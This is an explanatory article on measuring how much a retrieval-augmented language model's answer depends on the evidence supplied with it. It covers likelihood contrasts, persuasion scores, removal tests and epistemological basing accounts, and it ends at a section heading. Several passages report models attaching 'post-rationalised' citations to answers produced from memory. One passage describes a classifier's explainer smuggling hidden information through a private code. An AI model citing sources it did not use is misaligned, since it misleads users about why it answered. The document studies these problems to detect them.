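# Measuring how much an AI system's answer depends on the evidence it was given

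## What does it mean for an answer to depend on its evidence?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing, and it learns many facts in the process. Search assistants and tools for legal or medical research often give such a model some documents along with the user's question and ask for an answer with citations. The documents are the model's *evidence*. An answer shows *evidential dependence* when the model gave that answer because of what the evidence contains. This can be hard to establish because the model may have learned the same answer in training, and could then have written the same words without using the documents.

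Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin", citing a supplied document that contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The answer is true and the document supports it. But the model would very probably have answered "Berlin" without any document, and it might have done so even if the document had named Munich. The user can't tell from the answer and citation whether the model relied on the document.

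### Documents and memory

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated with the earlier tokens already in place. For a question q, evidence e and an answer a made up of the tokens a₁ to aₙ:

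P(a|q,e) = P(a₁|q,e) × P(a₂|q,e,a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q,e,a₁,…,aₙ₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 therefore has a probability of about 0.84. An experimenter can feed in the question followed by any answer and read off the probability of each token in turn, even if the model would not have written that answer itself. This lets the experimenter score one fixed answer under different conditions. With the evidence present, the result is the *evidence-given probability*, P(a|q,e). With the question alone, it is the *evidence-free probability*, P(a|q). If the experimenter changes the content of the evidence, the result is the *edited-evidence probability*, P(a|q,e'), where a is still the original answer. All three are probabilities that the model writes a particular string of tokens, not that the string is true.

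The usual way to supply evidence is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each question, a retriever selected the few most relevant chunks, and a language model wrote the answer from the question and those chunks. They called the chunks the system's *non-parametric memory*. Its *parametric memory* was the information stored in the language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many later systems paste the retrieved text into the prompt, as *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) describes, but the division between the two memories is the same.

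That first system used both memories. When none of the retrieved chunks contained the right answer, it still answered 11.8% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a collection of real users' queries. A system that could only copy from the chunks would have scored zero. On other questions, its answers depended heavily on the documents. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. It named the right person about 70% of the time when the copy matched the date asked about, and 12% or 4% of the time when it didn't, depending on which copy it used.

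The system can even switch between the two memories within a single phrase. When it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied heavily on one retrieved document for the word "Sun", but on no particular document for the rest of the title *The Sun Also Rises*. The language model could also finish that title without any documents.

### Truth, support and dependence

Truth, support and dependence are three properties of an answer that are easy to confuse. An answer is true if it describes the world correctly. Support is a relation between texts: the evidence, if true, gives a reason to accept the answer. Dependence concerns whether the evidence affects the answer the model gives. *ProvenAI* (2026), a method for tracing answers to documents, scores roughly these three properties separately. It checks whether the answer matches a reference answer, whether the cited documents are the expected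 ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

Each property can be present without the others. Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened, which was in 1889.

| What happens | True | Supported | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage gives the tower's height and no dates. The model answers 1889 from memory. | yes | no | no |
| The passage misprints the opening year as 1887. The model learned the same error in training and would answer 1887 whatever the passage contained. | no | yes | no |
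| The passage gives only the start of building work, in 1887. The model would otherwise have answered 1889, but answers 1887. | no | no | yes |
| The passage gives 1889. The model answers 1889, and would do so whatever the passage contained. | yes | yes | no |
| The passage misprints the opening year as 1887. The model would otherwise have answered 1889, but follows the passage. | no | yes | yes |
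| The passage mentions a hotel that opened nearby in 1889. The model would otherwise have guessed 1887, but copies the hotel's year. | yes | no | yes |

In practice, a passage sometimes causes a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise get right. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) calls this "parametric memory suppression" when the model answers correctly with no documents but incorrectly with retrieval. One explanation it offers is that some models' training favours supplied text over memory. More dependence on the evidence is therefore not always better, and how much a user should want varies with the task. Suppose a document names one person as a film's director and the model learned another name in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that the document's name is the right answer if the user asks the model to answer from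 the document, but the wrong one if the user asks it to answer from its own knowledge.

Evaluators most often check for support. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, describe an established test in which a source P supports a statement s if a reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s". Automated versions use a second model to judge whether one text entails another. The judgement can be more detailed than yes or no. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* proposes sorting support into kinds, such as quotation, paraphrase, deduction and induction.

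However fine its categories, a check of support takes only two inputs, the answer and the evidence, as Karpowicz (2025) notes in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. Such a check cannot detect dependence, because two models that give the same answer to the same passage must get the same support score, even if one would have given that answer to any passage. Worledge and colleagues call a source *corroborative* if it supports the output and *contributive* if it influenced the output. They were mainly considering the influence of training data, but Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, apply both terms to passages supplied with the question.

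### Correct citations and faithful citations

The same distinction applies to citations. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a correct citation *faithful* if the system retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Neither word implies that the statement is true. If a model reads a false date in a document, repeats it and cites the document, the citation is both correct and faithful.

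A citation that is correct but unfaithful usually comes from *post-rationalisation*, in which the model produces an answer first and then attaches a document that fits it. In the Berlin example, the document about the capital fits. Had the retriever also found a page about Berlin's night-life, a model that only matched words might have cited that too, and the citation would have been incorrect as well as unfaithful, which is easier to catch. Abbas and colleagues observe that picking a source to match a finished answer automatically makes the two agree, so the citation passes a check for agreement. Such citations are common. Four of the six models they tested attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as to answers from the passages. Training for correct answers does not seem to prevent post-rationalisation, judging by the search agents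 in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026).

Whether an answer depends on its evidence matters even when the answer is true and the document supports it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The user loses nothing today. But suppose the hospital replaces that document next month because the advice has changed. A user who has seen a long run of correct citations will expect the answer to change too, but if the answer came from memory, there is no reason why it should.

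Researchers disagree about whether this dependence can be detected from outside the model. Van Dort and Heuss argue that faithfulness does not show in a model's inputs and outputs, because identical text can come from a document or from memory, and that researchers must therefore look at the model's internal computation. This is plainly right for a single answer, but Abbas and colleagues give a definition that anyone can apply by using more than one answer. They change a fact in the passages, ask again, and count the original answer as coming from memory if the model repeats it.

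The editing test does not quite match the causal definition, though. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that a model that had been citing a document faithfully may give the same answer from memory after someone alters the document. Suppose a model takes "Berlin" from the document when the document and its memory agree, but answers "Berlin" from memory when the document says "Munich". Its original citation was faithful, but the editing test would count the answer as coming from memory. Only evidence about the model's internals could settle such a case. The editing test is still more useful for someone who wants to know whether answers will follow the documents.

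### The basing relation

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, worked on this problem long before language models existed. They distinguish having a good reason for a belief from holding the belief because of that reason. They call the link between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it the *basing relation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* surveys attempts to define it.

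In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter illustrate the distinction with a woman named Sam who believes that it will rain and has seen a reliable forecast giving a 95% chance of rain. In the first version, she doesn't trust forecasts and believes it because she woke up feeling sure. In the second, she believes it because of the forecast. Her evidence is equally good in both, and philosophers say that the proposition is justified for her in both (*propositional justification*). Her believing it is justified only in the second version, where she relies on the forecast (*doxastic justification*). In the first version, Sam is much like a model that has the right document in its prompt and answers from memory.

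On the *causal account*, a person bases a belief on a reason if the reason causes or sustains the belief. A long-standing problem with this account is that one belief can help cause another without being evidence for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man's belief that he sees Sylvia agitates him so much that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Similarly, when the model copied the hotel's opening year, the passage changed the answer without being a reason for it.

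Kevin McCain's version of the causal account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, is the closest to an experiment. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y in a regular way once any redundant causes are set aside. Only direct causes count as bases. An experimenter can intervene on a prompt far more easily than on a person, by deleting or rewriting a passage and running the model again. It is harder to set aside the redundant cause, which here is the model's memory.

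*Counterfactual accounts* define basing by what would have happened under different conditions. In the simplest version, a belief is based on a reason if the person would not have held the belief without it. In a related dispositional account, described in Bondy (2017), *Epistemic basing relation*, the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. Marshall Swain's account also admits a reason that played no part in causing the belief, provided that it would have caused the belief if the actual causes had been missing. In the Berlin example, the answer stays the same without the document, so on the simple version it is not based on the document. But if the model had never learned about Germany, the document would presumably have produced the same answer, and then Swain's account would count it as a basis.

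*Doxastic accounts* replace the causal requirement with a requirement that the person believe the reason is a good one. Applying this account to language models is a problem because the nearest equivalent in their output is the citation, and a model could then base its answer on a document merely by citing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection about people. A cult member may accept his leader's claim that his belief in God is a good reason for all his other beliefs without basing those beliefs on it.

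The best-known argument against requiring a causal link is an example Keith Lehrer published in 1971. A lawyer defends a man accused of eight murders. The evidence indicates that the client committed seven of them, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer, who has absolute faith in tarot cards, comes to believe from a reading that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that he recognizes as proof of this. But the murders are so horrible, and the wish to have found the culprit so strong, that the reasoning alone could never have convinced him. Only his faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer held that the reasoning nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. If so, a belief can be based on a reason that neither caused it nor sustains it.

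Philosophers have never agreed about this. Alvin Goldman replied that if Lehrer's lawyer believes solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to say that he knows or is justified. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the debate, similarly argues that the example works only if the evidence makes no difference to the belief, and that once this is clear, the claim to knowledge looks doubtful. Bondy and Carter defend Lehrer with a cleaner case, in which brain scientists have made the evidence causally inert for a lawyer who still reasons through it skilfully and recognises its force. They argue that she has drawn an inference from the evidence, and that this is enough for her belief to be based on it. They do not claim that Lehrer's lawyer knows his client is innocent, because he could so easily have drawn a different card.

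Measuring dependence does not require settling this dispute. Even if Lehrer is right that the lawyer bases his belief on the evidence, a colleague cannot learn from the lawyer's opinion which conclusion the evidence supports, because with the same cards the lawyer would have held the same opinion had the evidence supported the opposite conclusion. Someone who reads a model's answer to learn what is in the documents is in the colleague's position, and needs the answer to depend causally or counterfactually on the documents.

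### Three cases

The counterfactual question has two forms, though. We can ask what the model would have answered without the evidence, or what it would have answered if the evidence had been different. Three invented cases show how the answers to these two questions can differ.

In case A, the question is when a small-town library opened. The original passage gives 1931, the edited passage gives 1947, and the model has no memory of the date. In cases B and C, the question is the year of the first Moon landing. The original passage gives 1969, which both models learned in training, and the edited passage gives 1974. The model in case B still bases its answer on the passage, while the model in case C does not use it. Every number is the probability of the original answer, which is 1931 in case A and 1969 in cases B and C.

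| Case | Evidence-free probability | Evidence-given probability | Edited-evidence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unknown fact | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| B: known fact, model follows the text | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| C: known fact, model ignores the text | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

In all three cases the original answer is true and the original passage states it outright. In case A, the answer 1931 becomes very unlikely whether the passage is removed or altered. In case B, removing the passage and altering it point to opposite conclusions. Without the passage, the model would most likely still have answered 1969, which suggests that the passage made little difference. But when the passage says 1974, the probability of 1969 falls to 0.05, which suggests that the answer depended on the passage. Case C has the same probabilities as case B both without the passage and with the original passage,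 and differs only when the passage is edited.

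## What does comparing an answer's probability with and without the evidence measure?

The most common kind of test needs only the first two columns of that table. It compares an answer's evidence-free probability with its evidence-given probability, and a score that does this is a *likelihood contrast*. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the answer, which is normally the text the model has already written.
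2. Feed the model the question, all the evidence and the answer, and add up the logarithms of the answer tokens' probabilities. The total is log P(a|q,e).
3. Feed the model the question and the answer without the evidence, and add up the logarithms again. The total is log P(a|q).
4. Subtract the second total from the first.

### Pointwise mutual information

The result is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, of the answer and the evidence. For any two events, PMI compares the probability that both happen with what that probability would be if the events were independent:

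PMI(a;e) = log [P(a,e) / (P(a) × P(e))]

Making every term conditional on the question gives the version that applies to a model's answer:

PMI(a;e|q) = log [P(a,e|q) / (P(a|q) × P(e|q))] = log [P(a|q,e) / P(a|q)]

The two forms are equal because P(a,e|q) = P(e|q) × P(a|q,e), so P(e|q) cancels and nobody has to work out how probable the documents themselves were. PMI is positive if the evidence makes the answer more probable, negative if it makes it less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. It is also one of several measures philosophers have proposed for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis.

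With natural logarithms, PMI is measured in *nats*. In case A, the library's opening date, PMI is log(0.95/0.02), or about 3.86 nats. In cases B and C, the Moon landing, it is log(0.98/0.90), or about 0.085 nats. PMI therefore separates the unknown fact from the known one, but gives the same score to the model that follows the passage and the model that ignores it.

The low score in cases B and C follows from a limit on PMI. No probability can exceed 1, so log P(a|q,e) is at most zero, and therefore:

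PMI(a;e|q) ≤ −log P(a|q)

The limit is 3.91 nats in case A but only 0.105 nats in cases B and C. Even the clearest passage could not have given 1969 a score above 0.105 nats, so the method works poorly for facts the model already knows.

PMI has no lower limit, and it doesn't measure how probable the answer is once the evidence is given. If the evidence raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, PMI is 6.9 nats, well above case A, but the model would still almost never give that answer.

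### PMI-FAITH

Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, turned PMI into a test for chatbots that discuss a document with a user. Their score, PMI-FAITH, puts the conversation so far, h, in place of the question. For a reply r and a document d:

PMI-FAITH(r,d,h) = log P(r|d,h) − log P(r|h)

Earlier measures compared the reply with the document alone, which fails when a reply makes sense only in the context of the conversation. One of them, Q², generates questions from a reply and checks whether the document gives the same answers. In a conversation about the film *Home Alone*, a reply called it a comedy, and Q² generated the question "What is it called?" It extracted "comedy" from the reply and the film's title from the document, so it wrongly counted the reply as unfaithful.

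Nandwani and colleagues tested PMI-FAITH on BEGIN, a set of 11,059 replies written by three models. Human annotators had marked 23.3% of the replies as fully attributable to the document. PMI-FAITH picked out 82% of these, and 61% of the replies it picked had been marked fully attributable. The harmonic mean of these two figures, called F1, was 0.697, compared with 0.610 for Q². When they left out the conversation, PMI-FAITH's F1 fell to 0.643. They also reported AUROC, the chance that a measure scores a random fully attributable reply above a random reply that isn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. PMI-FAITH reached 0.907, and the best measure not based on PMI reached 0.804.

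These are good results, but the annotators judged whether the document supported the reply, and nobody checked whether the model that wrote the reply had used the document. The probabilities came from BLOOM-560m, a small model that had written none of the replies.

The same team also used PMI to write replies, by choosing tokens partly for their PMI with the document. When PMI had half the weight and any token in the vocabulary could be chosen, 55% of the replies contained grammatical errors, compared with 7% when PMI had no weight. With PMI alone, the output was no longer English, and one reply began "Cheyne Lauren sisters Vel Lauren wear". Such errors are to be expected, because a token's PMI is higher when the document makes the token more probable, even if it is still very improbable.

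### Measuring the change across all answers

PMI follows a single answer. To capture the effect of a passage on everything the model might have answered, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define a *persuasion score*:

ψ(e,q) = Σₐ P(a|q,e) × log [P(a|q,e) / P(a|q)]

Averaging PMI over all possible answers, weighting each by its probability given the evidence, gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without the evidence. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the evidence doesn't change the probability of any answer.

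Du and colleagues then average the persuasion score over many possible pieces of evidence, each weighted by its probability. The result is the question's *susceptibility score*:

χ(q) = Σₑ P(e) × ψ(e,q) = H(A|q) − H(A|q,E)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, so χ is the average amount by which learning the evidence reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. This is the mutual information between evidence and answer. It ranges from zero, when the evidence never affects the answer, to H(A|q), when the evidence determines the answer.

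The susceptibility score separates cases B and C because it averages over evidence with different contents, including the edited passage, which PMI does not use. If the original and edited passages are equally likely and we count only two outcomes, 1969 and anything else, susceptibility is 0.54 nats in case B and 0.03 nats in case C, out of a possible 0.69.

The formula for χ holds only if P(a|q), the answer distribution without evidence, is the average of the distributions with evidence. In case B, that average gives the answer 1969 a probability of 0.515, but the model gives it 0.90 when asked the question without evidence. Averaging persuasion scores using the 0.90 would give 1.02 nats instead of 0.54.

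Du and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or official language. They put short statements before questions about real and invented people and places. With open-ended questions, statements that mentioned the question's subject had significantly higher persuasion scores than statements that did not, for at least 95% of the kinds of fact. Familiar subjects were less susceptible than invented ones, but this difference was less consistent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was significant for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open-ended questions and 61 with yes–no questions.

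To save computation, they looked only at the probabilities of the first token after the question. This can make the scores less clear when the answer in the evidence and the answer in the model's memory begin with the same token.

KL divergence also has no direction. Suppose a model rates a film 1 out of 9, and gives ratings of 2 and 9 the same small probability. A review that moves its rating to 2 then has the same persuasion score as a review that moves it to 9. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, therefore let the experimenter choose a target and measure how far the evidence moves the model towards it. They use the Wasserstein distance W, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where the experimenter sets the cost of moving probability between each pair of answers. For a target distribution σ, the *targeted persuasion score* is:

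TPS = W(P(·|q), σ) − W(P(·|q,e), σ)

If σ puts all its probability on one answer a*, all the model's probability has to move there, so W is the average distance from the model's answers to a*. The simplest version sets this distance to 1 for every wrong answer. TPS is then P(a*|q,e) − P(a*|q), which runs from −1 to 1. For ratings from 0 to 9, the distance can be the gap between two ratings divided by 9. If the target is 9, a review that moves the model from being certain of a 3 to being certain of a 7 then scores 6/9 − 2/9, or about 0.44. The simplest version would score it 0, because the probability of a 9 hasn't changed.

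As a check, Nguyen and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for the official languages of 500 places. Before each question, they gave it a false statement, such as that Brazil's official language is French. TPS towards the false answer was generally higher when the model adopted that answer. Some statements also scored high without changing the model's top answer, so someone reading only the answers would miss their effect.

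### ConSens

Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, compare perplexities instead of probabilities. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so a surprising token has a high perplexity. They average the perplexities of an answer's tokens with the evidence (P_C) and with an empty context (P_E), and squeeze the ratio into a range from −1 to 1:

ConSens = 2/(1 + e⁻ʳ) − 1, where r = log(P_E/P_C)

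This simplifies to (P_E − P_C)/(P_E + P_C). For an answer of one token, r is exactly its PMI.

The average leaves out function words such as "a" and "and", as well as words that already appear in the question, because the evidence is unlikely to affect them much. In the example given, the question asks what David Baker is known for, and the answer is that he is a biochemist and computational biologist, so only "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist" count. A passage about a scientist who designs proteins cuts the perplexity of "biochemist" from about 4,800 to 264 and scores 0.91. A passage describing him as an English footballer makes the word far more surprising and scores below −0.9. Averaging raw perplexities lets the most surprising words dominate, so "biologist" hardly affects either score. After "computational", its perplexity is only about 1.6 or 1.7 with either passage or with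 none.

Vankov and colleagues tested the ConSens score in three ways. On questions about Wikipedia passages, they compared answers that ChatGPT wrote with the passage and without it, and the score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.92. They then took 657 questions about biomedical abstracts and deleted the two sentences on which each question was based. The average score for the same answers fell from 0.95 to 0.27, and the AUROC was 0.93. A commercial metric that uses GPT-4 to judge whether the context supports the answer had an AUROC of only 0.75 on that test. In the last test, the context contained three abstracts, and they removed one at a time. In 89% of cases, the score was lowest when they removed the relevant abstract.

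The table gives the main scores for the three cases when the only possible outcomes are the original answer and "anything else." The targeted score uses the original answer as its target, and susceptibility is again calculated with the original and edited passages equally likely.

| Score | Case A: unknown fact | Case B: follows the text | Case C: ignores the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI (nats) | 3.86 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
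| Persuasion score (nats) | 3.52 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Targeted persuasion score | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ConSens | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Susceptibility score (nats) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

### Images as evidence

The same contrast works for models that answer questions about pictures, but experimenters must decide what a missing picture looks like. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, use an all-black image. For a claim c of n tokens about an image x:

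s(x,c) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(black), where ℓ(v) = (1/n) × Σₜ log P(cₜ|v, prompt, c₁…cₜ₋₁)

For claims that an object is present, this comparison separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.82 on the model LLaVA-1.5, but for claims that one object is to the left or right of another, the AUROC was only 0.57. The real picture makes "the cup is left of the plate" and "the cup is right of the plate" more probable by about the same amount, presumably because it shows a cup and a plate. Xu and colleagues then replaced the black image with a mirror image of the original, which makes true claims about left and right false and false ones true. The AUROC for these claims rose to 0.77. This is not strictly a comparison between evidence and no evidence, because the mirror image is evidence for the opposite claim.

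Tiwari, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Counts*, keep the whole image in both conditions and add a close-up. One close-up, z⁺, shows the part of the image that matters to the question, and the other, z⁻, shows an irrelevant part. Their *contrastive evidence gap* is the average over the answer's tokens of:

Δₖ = log P(yₖ|x,z⁺,y₁…yₖ₋₁) − log P(yₖ|x,z⁻,y₁…yₖ₋₁)

Here x is the full image and the question. On 115 questions about small details in large photographs, the gap predicted whether each of three models answered correctly, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98. It was especially good at identifying wrong answers that the model was confident in. On questions about the relative position of objects, which need the whole scene, the gap had no predictive value beyond the model's own confidence.

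Both conditions include an extra picture, so the gap in the answer's probability excludes the effect of merely adding one. But the gap measures only what the right close-up adds to the full image, which the model already has. If the model can read the detail from the full image, the gap will be small even though the answer depends entirely on that image.

### Choices that change the score

The choice of "no evidence" baseline also matters for text. Vankov and colleagues also scored the David Baker answer after the nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." Compared with an empty context, that sentence doubled the perplexity of "computational" and cut that of "biochemist" by about a third. Using it as the baseline would therefore raise the PMI of "computational" with the protein passage from 3.2 to 3.9 nats and lower that of "biochemist" from 2.9 to 2.5. An irrelevant text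 is not a neutral substitute for an empty prompt, although it has the advantage of keeping the prompt's form the same.

An empty prompt can also mislead because many systems instruct the model to answer only from the documents. If the model in case B has that instruction and usually declines to answer without a passage, the probability of 1969 without the passage might be 0.10 instead of 0.90. The PMI would then rise from 0.085 to 2.28 nats, although what the model learned about the date in training is the same.

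The experimenter must also decide whether to add up the tokens' scores or average them. The sum is the PMI of the whole answer, but it can be larger for longer answers. The average makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it dilutes the scores of the tokens that the evidence affects. If a sentence of twenty tokens contains one date that scores 3.86 nats and nineteen tokens that the evidence doesn't affect, the sum is 3.86 and the average is 0.19. Earlier words in the answer can also lower a fact's score by making it predictable without the evidence. Once the answer has mentioned Apollo 11, for example, the model can predict 1969 without the passage.

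A third option is to score only the token in dispute. Abbas and colleagues compared several such scores on the same claims, using their editing test to determine which answers came from memory. The contrast at the disputed token had a mean AUROC of 0.79 across six models, compared with 0.67 for the likelihood of the whole sentence and 0.70 for ConSens. Scoring a single token helps only if the experimenter knows in advance which word the claim depends on.

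The choice of scoring model affects what the result means, even when it barely changes the numbers. Vankov and colleagues scored answers written by ChatGPT and GPT-4o with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which they chose because small models tend to rely more on the context than on memory. Larger Llama models did about as well on the first two tests, but on the three-abstract test the AUROC fell from 0.88 with the smallest model to 0.82 with the largest. Nandwani and colleagues tried eight scoring models and found that F1 varied by only 0.02.

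This stability is useful for checking whether the evidence supports an answer. But a second model's probabilities don't measure how much the answer depended on the evidence, because they show how the evidence affects the second model. The score therefore has the same limitation as any check that takes only the answer and the evidence as inputs. Measuring dependence this way requires the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer.

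Those probabilities are often unavailable. The procedure needs the probability of every token in a text that the experimenter supplies, but many commercial models return only text or give probabilities only for the tokens they generate. This rules out an exact likelihood contrast on systems that many people use. For short answers, an experimenter can ask the same question many times with and without the evidence and count how often the answer appears, but a long answer may never recur word for word. In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech estimate PMI from prompts alone by asking a language model for probabilities and giving it a list of candidates that includes "other". But the probability a model gives in its reply may differ from its actual probability of producing that answer.

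### The Merlin-Arthur protocol

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, set out to prove that at least a certain amount of information passes from a document to an answer. They adapted a training method from *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), which covers programs that sort images or rows of data into classes.

In their version, Arthur is the language model, while Merlin and Morgana are procedures that hide parts of the document. Merlin hides the parts that help least with the right answer, and Morgana hides the parts that help most, to cause a wrong answer. To find these parts, the procedures block Arthur's attention to one sentence or token at a time and record how the probabilities of its answers change. Arthur trains on the original document and both altered versions, with no labels to tell them apart. The training rewards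 the right answer on the original and on Merlin's version, and either the right answer or a refusal on Morgana's.

Morgana is there to stop Merlin and Arthur from developing a private code. In one experiment with the earlier classifiers, Merlin was penalized for revealing a person's sex and conveyed it through working hours and education instead. Morgana could exploit this code by switching the same features.

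The guarantee starts from two error rates. The *completeness error*, ε_c, is how often Arthur fails to give the right answer on Merlin's version. The *soundness error*, ε_s, is how often Morgana's version leads to a wrong answer. Together they give an approximate lower limit on the precision Q, which is how reliably the selected text indicates the right answer:

Q ≳ 1 − ε_c − ε_s/(1 − ε_c + ε_s)

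The information I that the selected text carries about the right answer then has a lower limit of its own:

I ≥ H(y) − H_b(Q), where H_b(Q) = −Q log₂ Q − (1 − Q) log₂(1 − Q)

Deiseroth and colleagues treat an open question as a two-way choice between the right answer and everything else. If the two are equally likely, H(y) is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. With both error rates at 10%, Q is at least 0.8 and H_b(Q) is at most 0.72, so the guaranteed minimum is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

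On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, ordinary fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced 98% completeness but only 26% soundness, so the guaranteed minimum was zero. With Merlin-Arthur training, completeness and soundness were both 90%, and the minimum was 0.31 of the available bit. Accuracy on the original documents was 83% with Merlin-Arthur training and 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. Completeness, soundness and the minimum were calculated only on questions the model answered correctly from the original documents.

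The guarantee has a serious gap because it doesn't account for answers from memory. A correct answer to Morgana's version counts as sound, even though Morgana has removed the evidence. A model that answered every question correctly from memory, without using the documents, would make no errors of either kind, and the formula would give it a full bit. The original method was less exposed to this problem because an image classifier receives only the part of the image that Merlin or Morgana selects. A language model also receives the question, which may be enough to produce the correct answer.

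A later post by Parcalabescu for the company Aleph Alpha, with the same main title, *Bounding Hallucinations*, closes this gap by requiring Arthur to abstain on Morgana's version. Under this stricter rule, the model that answers everything from memory is always unsound. But a model like the one in case B, which follows the passage whenever the date is there, is also unsound if it answers 1969 from memory after Morgana removes the date. The rule tests whether a model abstains without the evidence, but a model's answers can depend on the evidence even if it doesn't abstain without it.

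Training can make a model do this. In one test, Parcalabescu gave models 100 legal questions about the case file for a hydrogen pipeline, 22 of which the file did not settle. The model recognised 20 of those 22 with Merlin-Arthur training and 11 without it. The training also changes what a likelihood contrast shows. Deiseroth and colleagues found that, before training, the probability of the right answer rose again when Morgana hid nearly the whole document, because the models relied on memory. After training, it no longer did. A trained model can therefore give an answer a low probability without the evidence, and so a high PMI, even if it still remembers the fact.

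The guarantee also depends on how good Morgana is. If Morgana misses a cut that would have produced a wrong answer, the measured soundness is too high, and so is the guaranteed minimum. Parcalabescu writes that a weak Morgana can only make the minimum too low, but that describes the case where Morgana leaves the decisive sentence in place and Arthur's correct answer counts as an error.

Even with a perfect Morgana, both error rates are averages over a set of test questions, so a system can have a high guaranteed minimum and still answer some questions from memory. The guarantee doesn't show which ones.

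## What does removing the evidence show?

Removing all the evidence gives one score for the evidence as a whole, so it can't show which passage or sentence mattered. Many *removal tests* therefore delete only part of the evidence. The experimenter then either measures the change in the original answer's probability or has the model answer again and checks whether the answer changes.

### Necessity and sufficiency

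A piece of evidence is *necessary* for an answer if the model stops giving the answer when that piece is removed. It is *sufficient* if the model still gives the answer when that piece is the only evidence left. Suppose the question is again when a small-town library opened, and the evidence consists of three sentences:

1. The library opened two years after the town hall.
2. The town hall opened in 1929.
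3. The library has a green roof.

The model answers 1931. These invented numbers give the probability of that answer for every possible selection of sentences:

| Sentences kept | Probability of 1931 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.05 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.93 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.95 |

Sentences 1 and 2 are each necessary, but they are sufficient only together. The sentence about the roof is neither necessary nor sufficient.

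Both ideas come from research on explaining the decisions of text classifiers. Researchers would erase the words that supposedly mattered most and expect the decision to change, or erase the least important words and expect it to stay the same, as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, building on earlier work, turned this into two scores for a *rationale*, a part of the text offered as the reason for a decision. If m(x) is the probability of the original decision given the text x, and r is the rationale:

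comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures whether the rationale is necessary, so a high score is good. The sufficiency score is confusingly named, because a *low* score means that the rationale is sufficient. A rationale made up of sentences 1 and 2 has a comprehensiveness of 0.93 and a sufficiency score of 0.02. With sentence 2 alone, comprehensiveness is almost the same, at 0.92, but the sufficiency score rises to 0.90.

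DeYoung and colleagues also found that the words people consider important may not be the ones that affect the model. They compared two ways of ranking the words in film reviews. One used the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word. The other, LIME, deletes random words and fits a simple model to the effects. The attention ranking agreed better with the words human readers had marked as reasons (0.42 against 0.28). But deleting LIME's top-ranked words reduced the probability of the decision more, by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random words.

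### Leave-one-out

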